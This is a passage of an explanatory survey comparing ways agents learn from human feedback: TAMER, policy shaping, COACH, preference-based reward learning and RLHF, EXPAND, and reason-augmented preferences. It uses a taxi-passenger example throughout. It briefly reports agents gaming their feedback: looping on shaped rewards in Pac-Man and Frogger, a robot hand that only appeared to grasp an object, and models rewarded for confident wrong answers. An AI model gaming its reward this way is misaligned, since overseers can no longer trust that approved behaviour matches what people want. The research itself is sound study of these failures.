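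This failure also occurs in experiments. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues used a program as the teacher in small versions of two video games. Agents that treated its labels as reward could loop endlessly when the labels were rare or wrong. In Frogger, where crossing the road earned 500 points, the experimenters had to limit each label to 1 point to stop the looping. In Pac-Man, the agent went back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost came near. Potential-based shaping, the form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged, would avoid such loops, but feedback from a person who clicks occasionally and sometimes makes mistakes won't satisfy its formula.

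Treating labels as reward has worked in some cases. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) mention a prosthetic arm and an agent that learned from many users in an online chat room. The chat-room project had problems as its users gave less feedback over time. When labels are treated as reward, a missing click counts as a reward of zero, so a passenger who stops clicking because the taxi now drives well lowers the value of driving well.

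### The click as approval to predict

TAMER avoids the pacing problem by ignoring the future. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the label the trainer would give to action a in state s, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

π(s) = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

At the door, the predicted label is 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so the agent walks out. In the terms of the first example, the discount factor is zero, which would normally make an agent far too short-sighted. According to slides from the University of Texas at Austin, this is acceptable here because the trainer already has long-term effects in mind, so each label is a full judgement of the behaviour rather than part of a total. Learning from the trainer becomes ordinary supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples. Knox and Stone later compared several discount factors for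 human labels and, according to Najar and Chetouani, found that zero worked best.

The labels also arrive late. By the time the passenger has noticed a jolt and found the button, the taxi has taken several other actions. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), a version of TAMER for agents that learn from images, spreads each label over the actions that might have prompted it. It treats the trainer's delay as equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds. If an action lasted from time tˢ to tᵉ and the label came at tᶠ, the label's weight for that action is the probability that the delay falls between tᶠ − tᵉ and tᶠ − tˢ.

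Suppose that the passenger presses "bad" ten seconds into the ride. If the taxi braked hard between the seventh and eighth seconds, the delay would have been between 2 and 3 seconds, which covers one second of the 3.8 that are possible, so braking gets a weight of 1/3.8, or 0.26. If the taxi was changing lanes between 5 and 6.5 seconds, only half a second of that falls within the permitted range, and the lane change gets 0.13. Whatever the taxi did in the last fifth of a second gets nothing, because nobody reacts that quickly. The program then adjusts Ĥ to reduce

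w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where w is the weight and h is the label. One click therefore puts some blame on innocent actions. Over many rides the bystanders vary while the hard braking recurs, so most of the blame should end up on the braking.

An agent that learns from images has far more parameters than fifteen minutes of human labelling could determine. Warnell and colleagues therefore first trained part of the network, without any labels, to compress and reconstruct images from random play. The human's labels then had to train only the remaining layers, and the program stored and reused old labels. People trained the agent to play the Atari game Bowling, and the measure of success was the game score. Several leading deep learning methods had scored 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270 after training times on the order of days. With fifteen minutes of human feedback, the agents scored higher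 than this and often beat the people who had trained them.

That last result supports the assumption that people can judge actions they cannot perform, since a trainer can presumably recognise a well-aimed ball without being able to time the throw. However, it comes from a single game in which standard methods were known to be weak. The method also depends on the trainer's foresight. If the passenger likes a quiet road that leads into a traffic jam, a taxi that chooses actions by predicted approval will take that road without accounting for the jam.

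### The click as evidence about the right action

Griffith and colleagues treat a label as a statement about the policy itself, namely whether an action is right in a given state. Their method, policy shaping, assumes that the teacher knows the answer but that each label has some chance of being wrong. The probability that a label is correct is the teacher's consistency, C.

The formula follows from counting. Suppose that an action has received g good labels and b bad ones. If the action is right, the probability of those labels is Cᵍ(1 − C)ᵇ, and if it is wrong, the probability is (1 − C)ᵍCᵇ. Starting from even odds and cancelling the factors that both expressions share leaves only the surplus d = g − b:

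probability that the action is right = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

If a teacher's consistency, C, is 0.8, one good label gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is good. A surplus of three good labels over bad ones raises this to 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.98. Twelve good labels and nine bad ones give the same result, because the surplus is still three. If C is 0.5, the labels are random, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many arrive.

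One advantage over treating labels as reward is that nobody has to decide how many points a "good" is worth. The agent also learns from the environment, and it combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose its experience favours holding speed over slowing down by 9 to 1, and a surplus of three good labels favours slowing down by 0.512 to 0.008, or 64 to 1. Together they favour slowing down by 64 to 9, a probability of about 0.88.

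In the main experiments, a program labelled the agent's actions using answers that a person had worked out by hand for every state, and success was measured by game score. On a scale where 0 is what the same learner earned without labels and 1 is the most it could have earned, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when every action got a correct label. Treating the labels as reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the program labelled only half the actions and got one label in five wrong, policy shaping still scored higher in Frogger, at 0.22 compared with 0.05. In Pac-Man it scored 0.13 and treating labels as reward scored 0.17, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

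These conditions favoured the method more than a passenger would. The program attached every label to the correct action, so delayed feedback was never a problem. Its errors were also independent, as the formula assumes. A person who misunderstands something will make the same error each time, and three identical mistakes would leave the agent 98% sure of the wrong answer. The teacher and the environment also agreed about the best action, so the experiment didn't test requests such as driving more slowly than the reward favours. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later used a neural network to extend the idea to larger problems. They found that the extended method matched or beat the alternatives on average, again in simulation.

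### The click as an estimate of advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that people's feedback on an action depends on how the agent behaved earlier, whereas TAMER and policy shaping both assume that a label for a given action in a given state means the same thing throughout training. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog whose moves were in fact scripted. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had watched the dog behave badly before gave its first step an average of 9.8, while those who had watched it behave well gave it −10.8.

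Those trainers were judging improvement, which the advantage measures. Suppose that, by the passenger's standards, taking a bend at full speed has a Q-value of 2, taking it a little slower has 5 and taking it gently has 8. While the taxi habitually takes bends at full speed, the middle option has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3. Once the taxi has learned to take bends gently, the same option has an advantage of 5 − 8 = −3. The gentle option's advantage starts at 6 and falls to zero as it becomes the habit. A trainer whose labels follow these advantages will praise the middle option at first, scold it later, and stop giving feedback once the taxi takes bends gently. TAMER would try to fit a single prediction to both the praise and the scolding.

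COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, applies each label directly to the policy. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, α for the learning rate and f for the trainer's label, the update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Moving θ along the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. A positive label moves θ in that direction, and a negative label moves it in the opposite direction. Dividing by the action's current probability corrects for the extra labels that likely actions receive because the agent takes them more often.

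A taxi that chooses between two actions using a softmax, a standard rule for turning scores into probabilities, might slow for a cup with a probability of 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, one label of +1 after it slows raises that probability to about 0.36. If the probability is already 0.9, the same label raises it only to 0.91. When the trainer gives no label, f is zero and the policy does not change.

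Training an agent on a person's judgements has a mathematical justification. Ordinary actor-critic algorithms use the same kind of update, but a second component, the critic, learns to estimate how much better or worse each step went than expected. On average, that estimate equals the advantage. If a person's labels also average out to the advantage, the person can replace the critic, and MacGlashan and colleagues show that the policy then converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change improves. Trainers would have to see inside the policy to know the advantage, so in practice they guess it from what the agent does.

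One of the paper's co-authors tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. Using a Nintendo Wii controller, the trainer taught it five behaviours, including following a pink ball and backing away from it, each in less than two minutes. The task had no built-in score, and success meant that the robot did what the trainer wanted, which is closer to the coffee drinker's situation than a game score is. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several steps.

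The TAMER robot also lost a behaviour it had learned. The trainer gave it many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, but when the trainer later gave a single reward for the same behaviour, the robot drove off. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so the predicted approval for staying fell below that for moving. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the praised action more likely. The comparison was informal, and its only trainer had helped to design one of the two methods and knew which techniques suited it, so a passenger might give feedback quite differently.

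The claim of convergence in COACH's name has also needed correction. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues analysed COACH with three kinds of label: rewards, statements about the right policy, and advantages. They found that it can behave sub-optimally with each, including advantages, the kind its designers intended. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three. Deep COACH, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), extends the original method to agents in Minecraft that learn only from raw images and a trainer's feedback.

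### Choosing the better of two clips

Absolute labels need a steady standard, and people's standards drift. A preference comparison asks for less. The user watches two short recordings of the agent and picks the better one. To learn from such choices, the system needs a model of how they depend on the reward the user has in mind, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards of clips A and B, then

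probability that the user prefers A = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

For total rewards of 3 and 1, this gives 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Totals of 103 and 101 give the same answer, because only the difference counts.

Nobody knows these totals at the start, so a neural network estimates them. It assigns a reward to each moment, adds up the rewards over each clip and predicts which clip the user will choose. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the user's choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.13 if the user picks A and 2.13 if the user picks B, so a surprising choice changes the rewards much more than an expected one.

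An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the learned reward. The new policy produces new clips, the user compares some of them, and the cycle repeats, which lets the user correct errors in the learned reward. If the first learned reward favours every step towards a door, the agent will pace back and forth, but the next round may show the user a clip of pacing beside a clip of leaving. The user picks the second, and the network is then trained to assign more reward to leaving. The earlier methods had no step in which the user saw how the agent had responded to the feedback and judged the whole stretch of behaviour.

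Leike and colleagues describe learning a reward from user feedback as separating what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it. They object to having users label an action's advantage or long-term value, because users would have to know roughly how to perform the task. With a learned reward, the user judges outcomes and the algorithm works out which actions led to them. The user also doesn't have to comment on every action, which would be impractical when an agent needs weeks of play to learn a game.

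Paul Christiano and colleagues established the pattern for deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Human contractors compared clips one or two seconds long. With about 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. Both sets of results were measured by task score, but the experimenters also taught behaviours that had no existing reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. In a driving game, a car learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with the other cars instead of passing them, even though the game's own score would have discouraged this.

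PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, reduced the number of comparisons needed. Before asking the user anything, the agent explores on its own, trying to reach as many different states as it can, so that the first clips differ enough to be worth comparing. It also keeps its old experience and recalculates the rewards in it whenever the reward network changes, whereas the earlier method discarded it. People taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 comparisons and taught a four-legged one to wave a front leg with 200. In most of the experiments, however, a program made the comparisons by consulting the task's real reward, and the paper measured success by the agent's score on the task.

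These numbers cover only the human's share of the work. Warnell and colleagues point out that the 2017 method needed on the order of 10 million simulator steps while the person was giving feedback, compared with a few thousand for *Deep TAMER*, which ran on a laptop. At one decision per second, 10 million steps would be almost four months of non-stop driving. That is feasible for a manufacturer with a good simulator, but not for a taxi that has to learn from the passenger on board.

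### Where the method stands now

Comparisons are now best known as a way of training language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips of a robot, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits the 2017 paper with popularising its standard form.

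By September 2026, RLHF had become one of several stages in training language models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows a model's initial exposure to text into three parts. Example answers first teach the model to follow instructions and use the right format. Preferences then shape its style and other qualities that are hard to measure. RLHF and related methods dominate this second part, which Lambert considers essential to a strong model. The third and newest part applies reinforcement learning to problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and provide the reward. Human comparisons therefore matter most for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define.

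*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists twelve families of method for agents other than language models. Two of them are interactive human shaping and preference-based reward learning, and some newer ones use large pretrained models to supply the signal. Such a model can also act as the judge, as in RDA. Judgements are then easy to obtain, but they rest on a guess about what a particular passenger wants.

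In most RLHF, the people who compare answers are not the people who will use the model. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and that it selected evaluators partly for agreement with its researchers' judgements. When evaluators' choices are pooled, the Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's inconsistency. Suppose that 70% of evaluators prefer a gentle taxi ride and 30% a fast one. The reward model fits this by giving the gentle ride a total reward 0.85 higher, as it would for a single person who chose the gentle ride 70% of the time. A taxi that maximises this reward drives everyone gently, including a passenger who is late for a train. Training a separate reward for each passenger would avoid this, but each passenger would have to supply enough comparisons.

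### Known limits of learning from comparisons

A reward model learns what people approve of when shown a clip, which may differ from what they want. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people judged 2D images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, so that it looked as if it had grasped the object. A taxi passenger comparing videos of rides filmed from the street would have the same problem, because the videos wouldn't show whether his coffee had spilled.

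More time and information do not always help. Human evaluators of machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Language models trained on human approval can sound confident when they are wrong, and evaluators may reward the confidence. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem, because training can reward any output that looks good but isn't. Lambert similarly warns that the learned reward is at best a stand-in for the real aim, so developers have to limit how hard they optimise it.

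A comparison between two clips doesn't show how strongly the user feels or which second of a clip decided the choice. If both clips end with spilled coffee, the user can only say which spill was better. The network has to infer the missing information from the pattern of many choices.

### What a label leaves out

Advocates of richer advice object most strongly that neither kind of label gives the reason for the user's judgement, and collecting more labels doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the passenger drinks coffee only on morning rides. He compares 500 pairs of clips from his own journeys and prefers the slower one whenever a cup is in view. A reward for driving slowly in the morning fits all 500 choices as well as a reward for driving slowly near a cup. Another 500 comparisons from the same rides will not separate the two, and the passenger will find out which one the taxi learned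 when he first takes coffee on an evening ride.

Defenders of simple judgements can answer part of this well. The system can train several reward models on the same choices and look for clips about which they disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did. If one model has learned to reward the cup and another the time of day, a single comparison of evening rides with and without coffee is enough to decide between them. But the system needs a recording or simulation of such a ride, and at least one model must have learned the right explanation. If they have all learned "morning", the system will find no disagreement to ask the user about. Casper and colleagues note that current ways of estimating a network's confidence can be unreliable.

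Defenders of this view also argue that people often don't know why a behaviour is good or bad, as with the humanoid's unnatural running. Someone who watches a game of Go can tell who won without knowing which move decided it. Asking for reasons in such cases makes the user trace outcomes to actions, which Leike and colleagues want the agent to do. A mistaken reason could also do more harm than no reason, since it would direct the learner's attention to the wrong thing.

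This argument is convincing for backflips and other behaviour that people can recognise but not easily describe. It is much less convincing for the taxi passenger with the coffee, who knows why he disliked the bend and could explain it in one sentence. The interface gives him only two buttons, so the taxi has to infer his reason from hundreds of clicks. A system could keep the buttons and also let him add a reason when he has one, as EXPAND does by letting users mark regions of an image.

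## The view that judgements should come with reasons

Supporters of richer advice want the agent to be able to use at least part of the passenger's one-sentence reason. Kambhampati and colleagues make the fullest case for this. They hold that an AI system should take advice and give explanations in concepts people already have, whatever it uses for its own calculations.

### The case for human concepts

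Kambhampati and colleagues apply their argument about mental load to all the raw data that a person and a machine might exchange, from pictures to recorded movements, which they call "space time signal tubes". People work with such data when they compare two clips of a taxi ride or study a heat map of the pixels that influenced a decision. The researchers suggest that people may have developed language because of this load. People even invent terms for skills they learn mainly by practice, as basketball players do for their moves.

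Kambhampati and colleagues accept that comparing clips can in theory convey any preference, including one that the user can't put into words, but they call comparisons "wildly cumbersome" when the user could simply state the wish. They want to add concepts to the other channels, not replace them, so their disagreement with defenders of simple judgements is smaller than it looks. Their claim about mental load is plausible, but they argue for it without reporting any measurements.

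A neural network can go on computing with pixels if an interface translates between its inputs and the user's terms. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead made the agent itself decide using readable concepts, such as the properties of objects and the relations between them. By inspecting those concepts, they found and fixed a previously unnoticed misalignment in the video game Pong. A translated explanation is less dependable for finding such problems because it only approximates what the network does. However, when the list of concepts is poor, an agent that can use only those concepts presumably performs worse than one that still uses pixels.

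### Collecting, grounding and missing concepts

For everyday concepts such as "cup", Kambhampati and colleagues would use existing image-recognition systems, whose makers have already collected the labelled examples. Specialised concepts have to come from users, developers or documents about the field, and shared databases could let many systems reuse them.

One way to ground a concept is to train a classifier, a program that decides whether the concept applies to a picture, on examples and counterexamples. The classifier should match what this user means by the word, which is easy for "cup" and harder for specialised terms. It will also make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the passenger holds a cup in 5% of the camera's frames, and that the classifier detects 95% of those cups but also reports a cup in 5% of the frames without one. Correct and false detections would each make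 up 4.75% of all frames, so half of the cups reported to the taxi as reasons to slow down would not be there. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the learning method must either tolerate such noise or check with the user.

The hardest problem is noticing that a concept is missing. The system can sometimes detect this when it is trying to explain itself. In an earlier project by the same group, a user could ask why the system had chosen one plan over another, and the program searched for an answer in the user's concepts. If it found none, it could infer that the list was incomplete. The system gets no such signal when it interprets a user's clicks or demonstrations, because some combination of the listed concepts will usually fit. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system should always keep some doubt about its interpretation, which reduces the damage but doesn't supply the missing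 concept.

### How EXPAND learns from a judgement and a reason

EXPAND (EXPlanation AugmeNted feeDback) implements a small part of this programme. The user labels an action good or bad and marks the objects in the picture that mattered. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a car approaches a stop sign. A trainer may not know the ideal steering angle, but can tell that braking was right and that the sign was the reason.

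The agent uses deep Q-learning. Its network takes in the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and gives a Q-value for every available action. Every few episodes (complete attempts at the task), the system replays one to the user and stores the user's labels. At each training step, it adjusts the network twice, once with experience from the environment and once with a sample of stored labels.

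EXPAND compares each label with the advantage that the network gives the action, and penalises the network where the two disagree. If the user calls action a good, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

L_good = Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)

where π(s) is the network's current favourite. If the user calls a bad, and a is that favourite, the loss is

L_bad = Q(s, a) − (Q(s, a₂) − m)

where a₂ is the best of the other actions and m is a margin, which Guan and colleagues set at 0.05. If a is not the favourite, a "bad" label costs nothing, because the network already agrees that something else is better.

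Suppose the network assigns values of 1.0 to braking, 1.2 to coasting and 0.7 to steering near the stop sign. "Good" for braking gives a loss of 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, and training raises the value of braking, lowers that of coasting, or both. "Bad" for coasting gives a loss of 1.2 − (1.0 − 0.05) = 0.25. If the value of coasting fell to 1.0, the loss would still be 0.05, so the two actions can't settle at a tie. "Bad" for steering gives no loss.

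Much like policy shaping, this treats a label as a statement about whether the action is right, regardless of how the agent currently behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's labels change as the agent improves, and EXPAND has no way to correct for that. Because it stores and reuses labels, a passenger's early praise for taking a bend slightly slower stays in the training data even after he has begun to praise only bends taken gently. The loss then pushes the network to rate both actions highest, which is possible only if they tie.

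The marks come in through altered copies of the picture. Let M be 1 for each pixel inside a marked box and 0 elsewhere, and let G(x) be the frame x after a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The altered frame is

x′ = M × x + (1 − M) × G(x)

so the stop sign stays sharp and everything around it blurs. (The equation printed in the paper has M and 1 − M the other way round, which would blur the sign, but the accompanying text describes this version.) EXPAND makes five copies of each labelled state with different strengths of blur. Twelve copies brought only slight further gains.

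Training uses the copies in two ways. The user's label applies to each copy as well as to the original, so one judgement becomes six examples. An invariance loss also penalises any change in the Q-values between the original state s and its copies:

L_inv = average over copies s′ and actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Suppose that on one copy the network gives braking 1.1, coasting 0.9 and steering 0.7. Braking now has the highest value, so something in the background must have been raising the value of coasting. The invariance loss for this copy is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13, and EXPAND adds a tenth of it to the loss from the labels. Training on the invariance loss alone could make the network as wrong on the copy as it is on the original. The "good" label for braking prevents this, because its loss is still 0.2 on the original and zero on the copy.

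Programs that learn from images often train on altered copies. Without a user's help, the changes have to be mild, such as shifting or cropping the picture slightly, because the program has no information about which parts matter. EXPAND can alter most of the frame because a user has marked the parts that matter. Guan and colleagues chose blurring because it adds nothing new to the picture. Painting over the background with black squares, for example, could mislead an agent in their taxi game, where a black square is the destination.

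Blurring also has a weakness in the case of the passenger who drinks coffee only on morning rides. Marking the cup should help stop the taxi from responding to the morning light instead, but a blur barely changes large, even areas such as a bright sky. The network could therefore still infer the time of day from the blurred copies, and neither loss would penalise this. Guan and colleagues suggest trying other alterations, such as moving or changing objects, and copies with darker or lighter skies would deal with this case.

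Drawing boxes on thousands of frames would be tedious, so EXPAND's interface detects and tracks objects automatically. In the driving game Enduro, it highlights all the cars and lanes, and the trainer only deselects the irrelevant ones or adds a box where the detector has failed. The interface applies each label and its marks to the frames shown between 0.2 and 2 seconds earlier. The detector also connects EXPAND with the argument for shared concepts. A marked region is raw image data, but when the user picks out "that car" and a detector finds the pixels, the exchange is closer to language. Kambhampati and colleagues call it "quasi-symbolic".

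### Tests with a simulated teacher

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on five games: Pixel-Taxi, where a taxi must deliver the right passenger across a small grid, and the Atari games Pong, Asterix, Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge. A program acted as the teacher, judging actions by using an agent that had already learned the game and marking relevant objects, such as the ball and both paddles in Pong, with hand-written rules. They ran each method five times from different random starting points and measured success by game score.

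In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly with about 35% fewer samples. In Enduro, where the agent had 1,000 steps per attempt to overtake as many cars as possible, it consistently scored above 60 after 80,000 steps, while DQN-TAMER, a deep-learning method based on TAMER that also uses the environment reward, needed 120,000. EXPAND also scored considerably higher than DQN-TAMER in Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge. However, in Montezuma's Revenge it did no better than the same agent trained on labels without the marks. Because the system asked for labels at fixed intervals, learning in fewer game steps also meant using less human feedback.

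Guan and colleagues checked whether the marks had helped merely by supplying more training pictures, and whether other methods that used the marks would have done as well.

| What the method does with the marks | Result compared with labels alone |
|---|---|
| Blurs everything else and requires the same judgement and Q-values (EXPAND) | Faster learning in four games, no difference in Montezuma's Revenge |
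| Trains a second network to predict the marks on new frames, then hides the rest of the picture (Ex-AGIL) | Better in Pong, worse in the visually more complex games |
| Penalises the agent when a heat map of its own attention differs from the marks (Attention-Align) | No usable policy in any of the five games |
| Ignores the marks and blurs or crops the whole frame | No improvement, and worse in some games |

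The last row is strong evidence that the reasons help, since the same kind of alteration failed without them. The comparison with the two attention-based rivals is weaker evidence, because Guan and colleagues themselves adapted both for the tests from supervised learning, where a program learns from fixed correct answers. They suggest that the second network may have predicted badly on unfamiliar frames, and that matching the user's attention may have conflicted with earning reward in reinforcement learning, which is already unstable.

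Later research supports the idea that the setting matters. *GazeAct* (2026) recorded where people looked while they operated a robot remotely, and trained a policy to imitate their actions and attend to the same places. Real gaze gave higher success on every task than attention targets from a general-purpose program or from the centre of the image. Matching attention therefore worked for imitation, where every frame comes with a fixed action to copy. Other systems feed the marks to the agent as an input. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting different kinds of human feedback, describes training a predictor on users' boxes, then either adding its map to the policy's input image as an extra layer or multiplying the image by it. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) lists similar uses of gaze, and another in which one network learns to predict both the person's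 gaze and the right action. The predictor's mistakes carry over to any policy that takes predicted marks as input, whereas EXPAND needs no marks after training.

The user can also say what doesn't matter. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), people judged whether a proposed change to the scene was relevant to the task, and the system could then vary the irrelevant features freely. If a passenger says that the colour of the seats, the weather and the advertisements outside don't matter, and a program can produce ten versions of each, those three answers yield 1,000 versions of one scene. However, the program must be able to edit those features convincingly.

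### The test with people

Three graduate students then trained agents in Enduro. They gave feedback every ten episodes, for about five minutes each time and up to thirty minutes in all, and each method ran three times. When they marked objects as well as labelling actions, they gave an average of 2,026 labels, against 2,405 when they only labelled actions. EXPAND, which uses the marked objects, still reached clearly higher scores for the same amount of trainer time.

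In this game, giving reasons reduced the number of labels by only 16%, and their benefit outweighed that loss. The conditions were favourable because cars and lanes are easy to detect and stay relevant for most of the game, so the trainers seldom had to change the selection. Even without reasons, the 2,405 labels in thirty minutes amount to one every 0.75 seconds, probably partly because of the rule that spread each key press over nearly two seconds of play. If so, the count is a poor measure of how many boxes anybody drew. Three graduate students are also unlikely to be representative of taxi passengers.

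A larger limitation is that everyone in these tests wanted only a good score, so the results show faster learning of a given task, not adjustment to a user's wishes. EXPAND's losses do not rule out such adjustment, since a passenger can mark his cup as easily as a trainer marks a car. But the passenger's labels would then have to overcome the environment reward, which in the experiments always favoured the same behaviour as the teacher.

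Marking is also a narrow kind of reason. By marking his cup, the passenger tells the taxi where to look, but not whether he objects to how full the cup is, how close it is to the edge or its being there at all. Researchers in robot imitation have begun to do without the user's marks. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) calls large-scale marking costly and prone to human error, and gaze difficult to use because people also see things they aren't looking at directly, so it has a vision-language model produce the maps. Grounding everyday objects this way takes much less work than it did when Guan and colleagues built their interface. The method works less well as a substitute for advice, because a model can work out what usually matters in a driving scene but not which part of it this passenger was objecting to.

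### Reasons attached to comparisons

Recent work mostly attaches reasons to preference comparisons. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) has the user choose between two clips and mark the moments that decided the choice. The method calculates how strongly each moment influences the learned reward and penalises differences from the user's marks. It resembles the attention-matching that failed in the EXPAND experiments, but it trains a reward model on recorded choices, which is more stable than training the agent directly. In tests on three simulated walking and hopping robots, with 700 comparisons from a simulated teacher, the marks could speed up learning as measured by the task's real reward. Marking moments works for any kind of sensor data, and the user doesn't need to understand the agent's inputs. It doesn't help a user who can tell which clip is better but not which moment made it better.

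In a written reason, the user can go further and name the feature itself. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method for cases like the coffee drinker's morning rides, where the true reason and an accidental one always occur together. A language model turns the reason into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and a second network turns each clip into a vector of the same length. ReCouPLe splits the clip's vector into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it, and calculates a reward from each. Training then requires the first reward to account for the user's choice and the second to be about equal for both clips.

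Suppose a user prefers clip A to clip B "because the cube is larger". Clip A earns a reward of 3 from the part along the reason and 1 from the rest, while clip B earns 1 and 2 respectively. Using only the part along the reason, the predicted probability that the user chooses A is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The rest of the reward differs by 1 between the clips, and training penalises the square of that difference. If the rest had been tracking colour, the penalty reduces colour's influence on the reward.

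The experiments tested such an accidental correlation. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each training task the larger cube always had the same colour. The test swapped the colours. With camera images and two training tasks, a reward model trained on choices alone picked the right clip only 17% of the time when the task was to pick up the cube, well below the 50% expected by chance, because it relied largely on colour. ReCouPLe reached 71% with two training tasks and 96% with four. In a version without images, attaching reasons to only a quarter of the choices raised accuracy from 54% to 78%. In other tasks, where several reasons could explain a choice, forcing the remainder to be equal was sometimes too strict, and a looser version did better.

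These are the clearest results in favour of reasons, because they address the confusion that more labels can't resolve. But a program supplied every choice and reason, and its reasons were always true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be noisy or costly to collect. A passenger who blames the bend when the problem was the braking would steer ReCouPLe towards the wrong feature as strongly as a correct reason would steer it towards the right one.

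Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used human judgements and got a less encouraging result. For each of 350 pairs of routes through a simulated off-road landscape, a person chose the better route and selected reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, and the robot then trained on the resulting reward combined with the task's own reward. Three people compared the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced each one. With the stronger of two weights on the human reward, they preferred the robot trained on choices alone in 23% of comparisons, and the one trained on choices and reasons in 67%.

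However, another version scored 82% without any reasons, using only the choices and a penalty on rewards that were very large or changed abruptly from one moment to the next. The penalty requires no extra work from the user. Using both the penalty and the reasons gave 80%. With the weaker weight, the penalty alone scored 68% and the combination 67%. The reasons seem to have helped mainly by steadying a reward model that had little data, which the simple penalty did equally well.

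The two studies are compatible. Nayak and colleagues gave their reward model a short list of relevant measurements, such as progress and distance from obstacles, so there were few accidental features for it to learn. They also used the reasons only as an extra prediction target. When Hwang and colleagues tried a similar approach in their two-task test with images, accuracy rose only from 17% to 29%. Reasons probably help most when the agent's inputs contain many misleading features and the method ties the judgement directly to the reason. Nobody has yet shown this with reasons from real users, which are the kind that matter for the taxi.

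With large language models, reasons no longer have to come from a user. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys agents that improve through feedback in ordinary language, which can come from a person, another program or the agent itself. A model can write plenty of feedback for itself, but that feedback is not evidence of what a user wants.

### Telling the user what is unclear

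A user can give a more useful reason if he knows what the agent is unsure about. *Themis* (2026), a software framework for learning from comparisons, can generate explanations of the clips before the user chooses between them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot tell the user what it is unsure about, based on how much each feature varies across the user's demonstrations. If someone carrying a cup always keeps it upright but passes a laptop at many distances, the cup's angle evidently matters, while the distance may be unimportant or the person may have overlooked it. The robot then says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

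Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When they were told which feature was unclear, their demonstrations raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed them what it had learned so far. Watching the robot was thus no better than getting no guidance, which supports the claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that raw behaviour is a poor way to show people what a machine has understood. But the effect was small, and the robot always named the right feature because the experimenters had chosen it. The experimenters also fixed the reward that the robot had to recover and explained it to the participants beforehand.

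*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) extends the approach to comparisons. A sentence names the unclear feature before the user makes ten choices. In the method of Merker and colleagues, the robot can ask only about features that somebody has already listed and taught it to measure. Because "laptop" is on its list, it can detect that the distance to a laptop varies. A taxi without "cup" on its list would ask the coffee drinker about speed or bends.

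## The view that users should adjust named traits of behaviour

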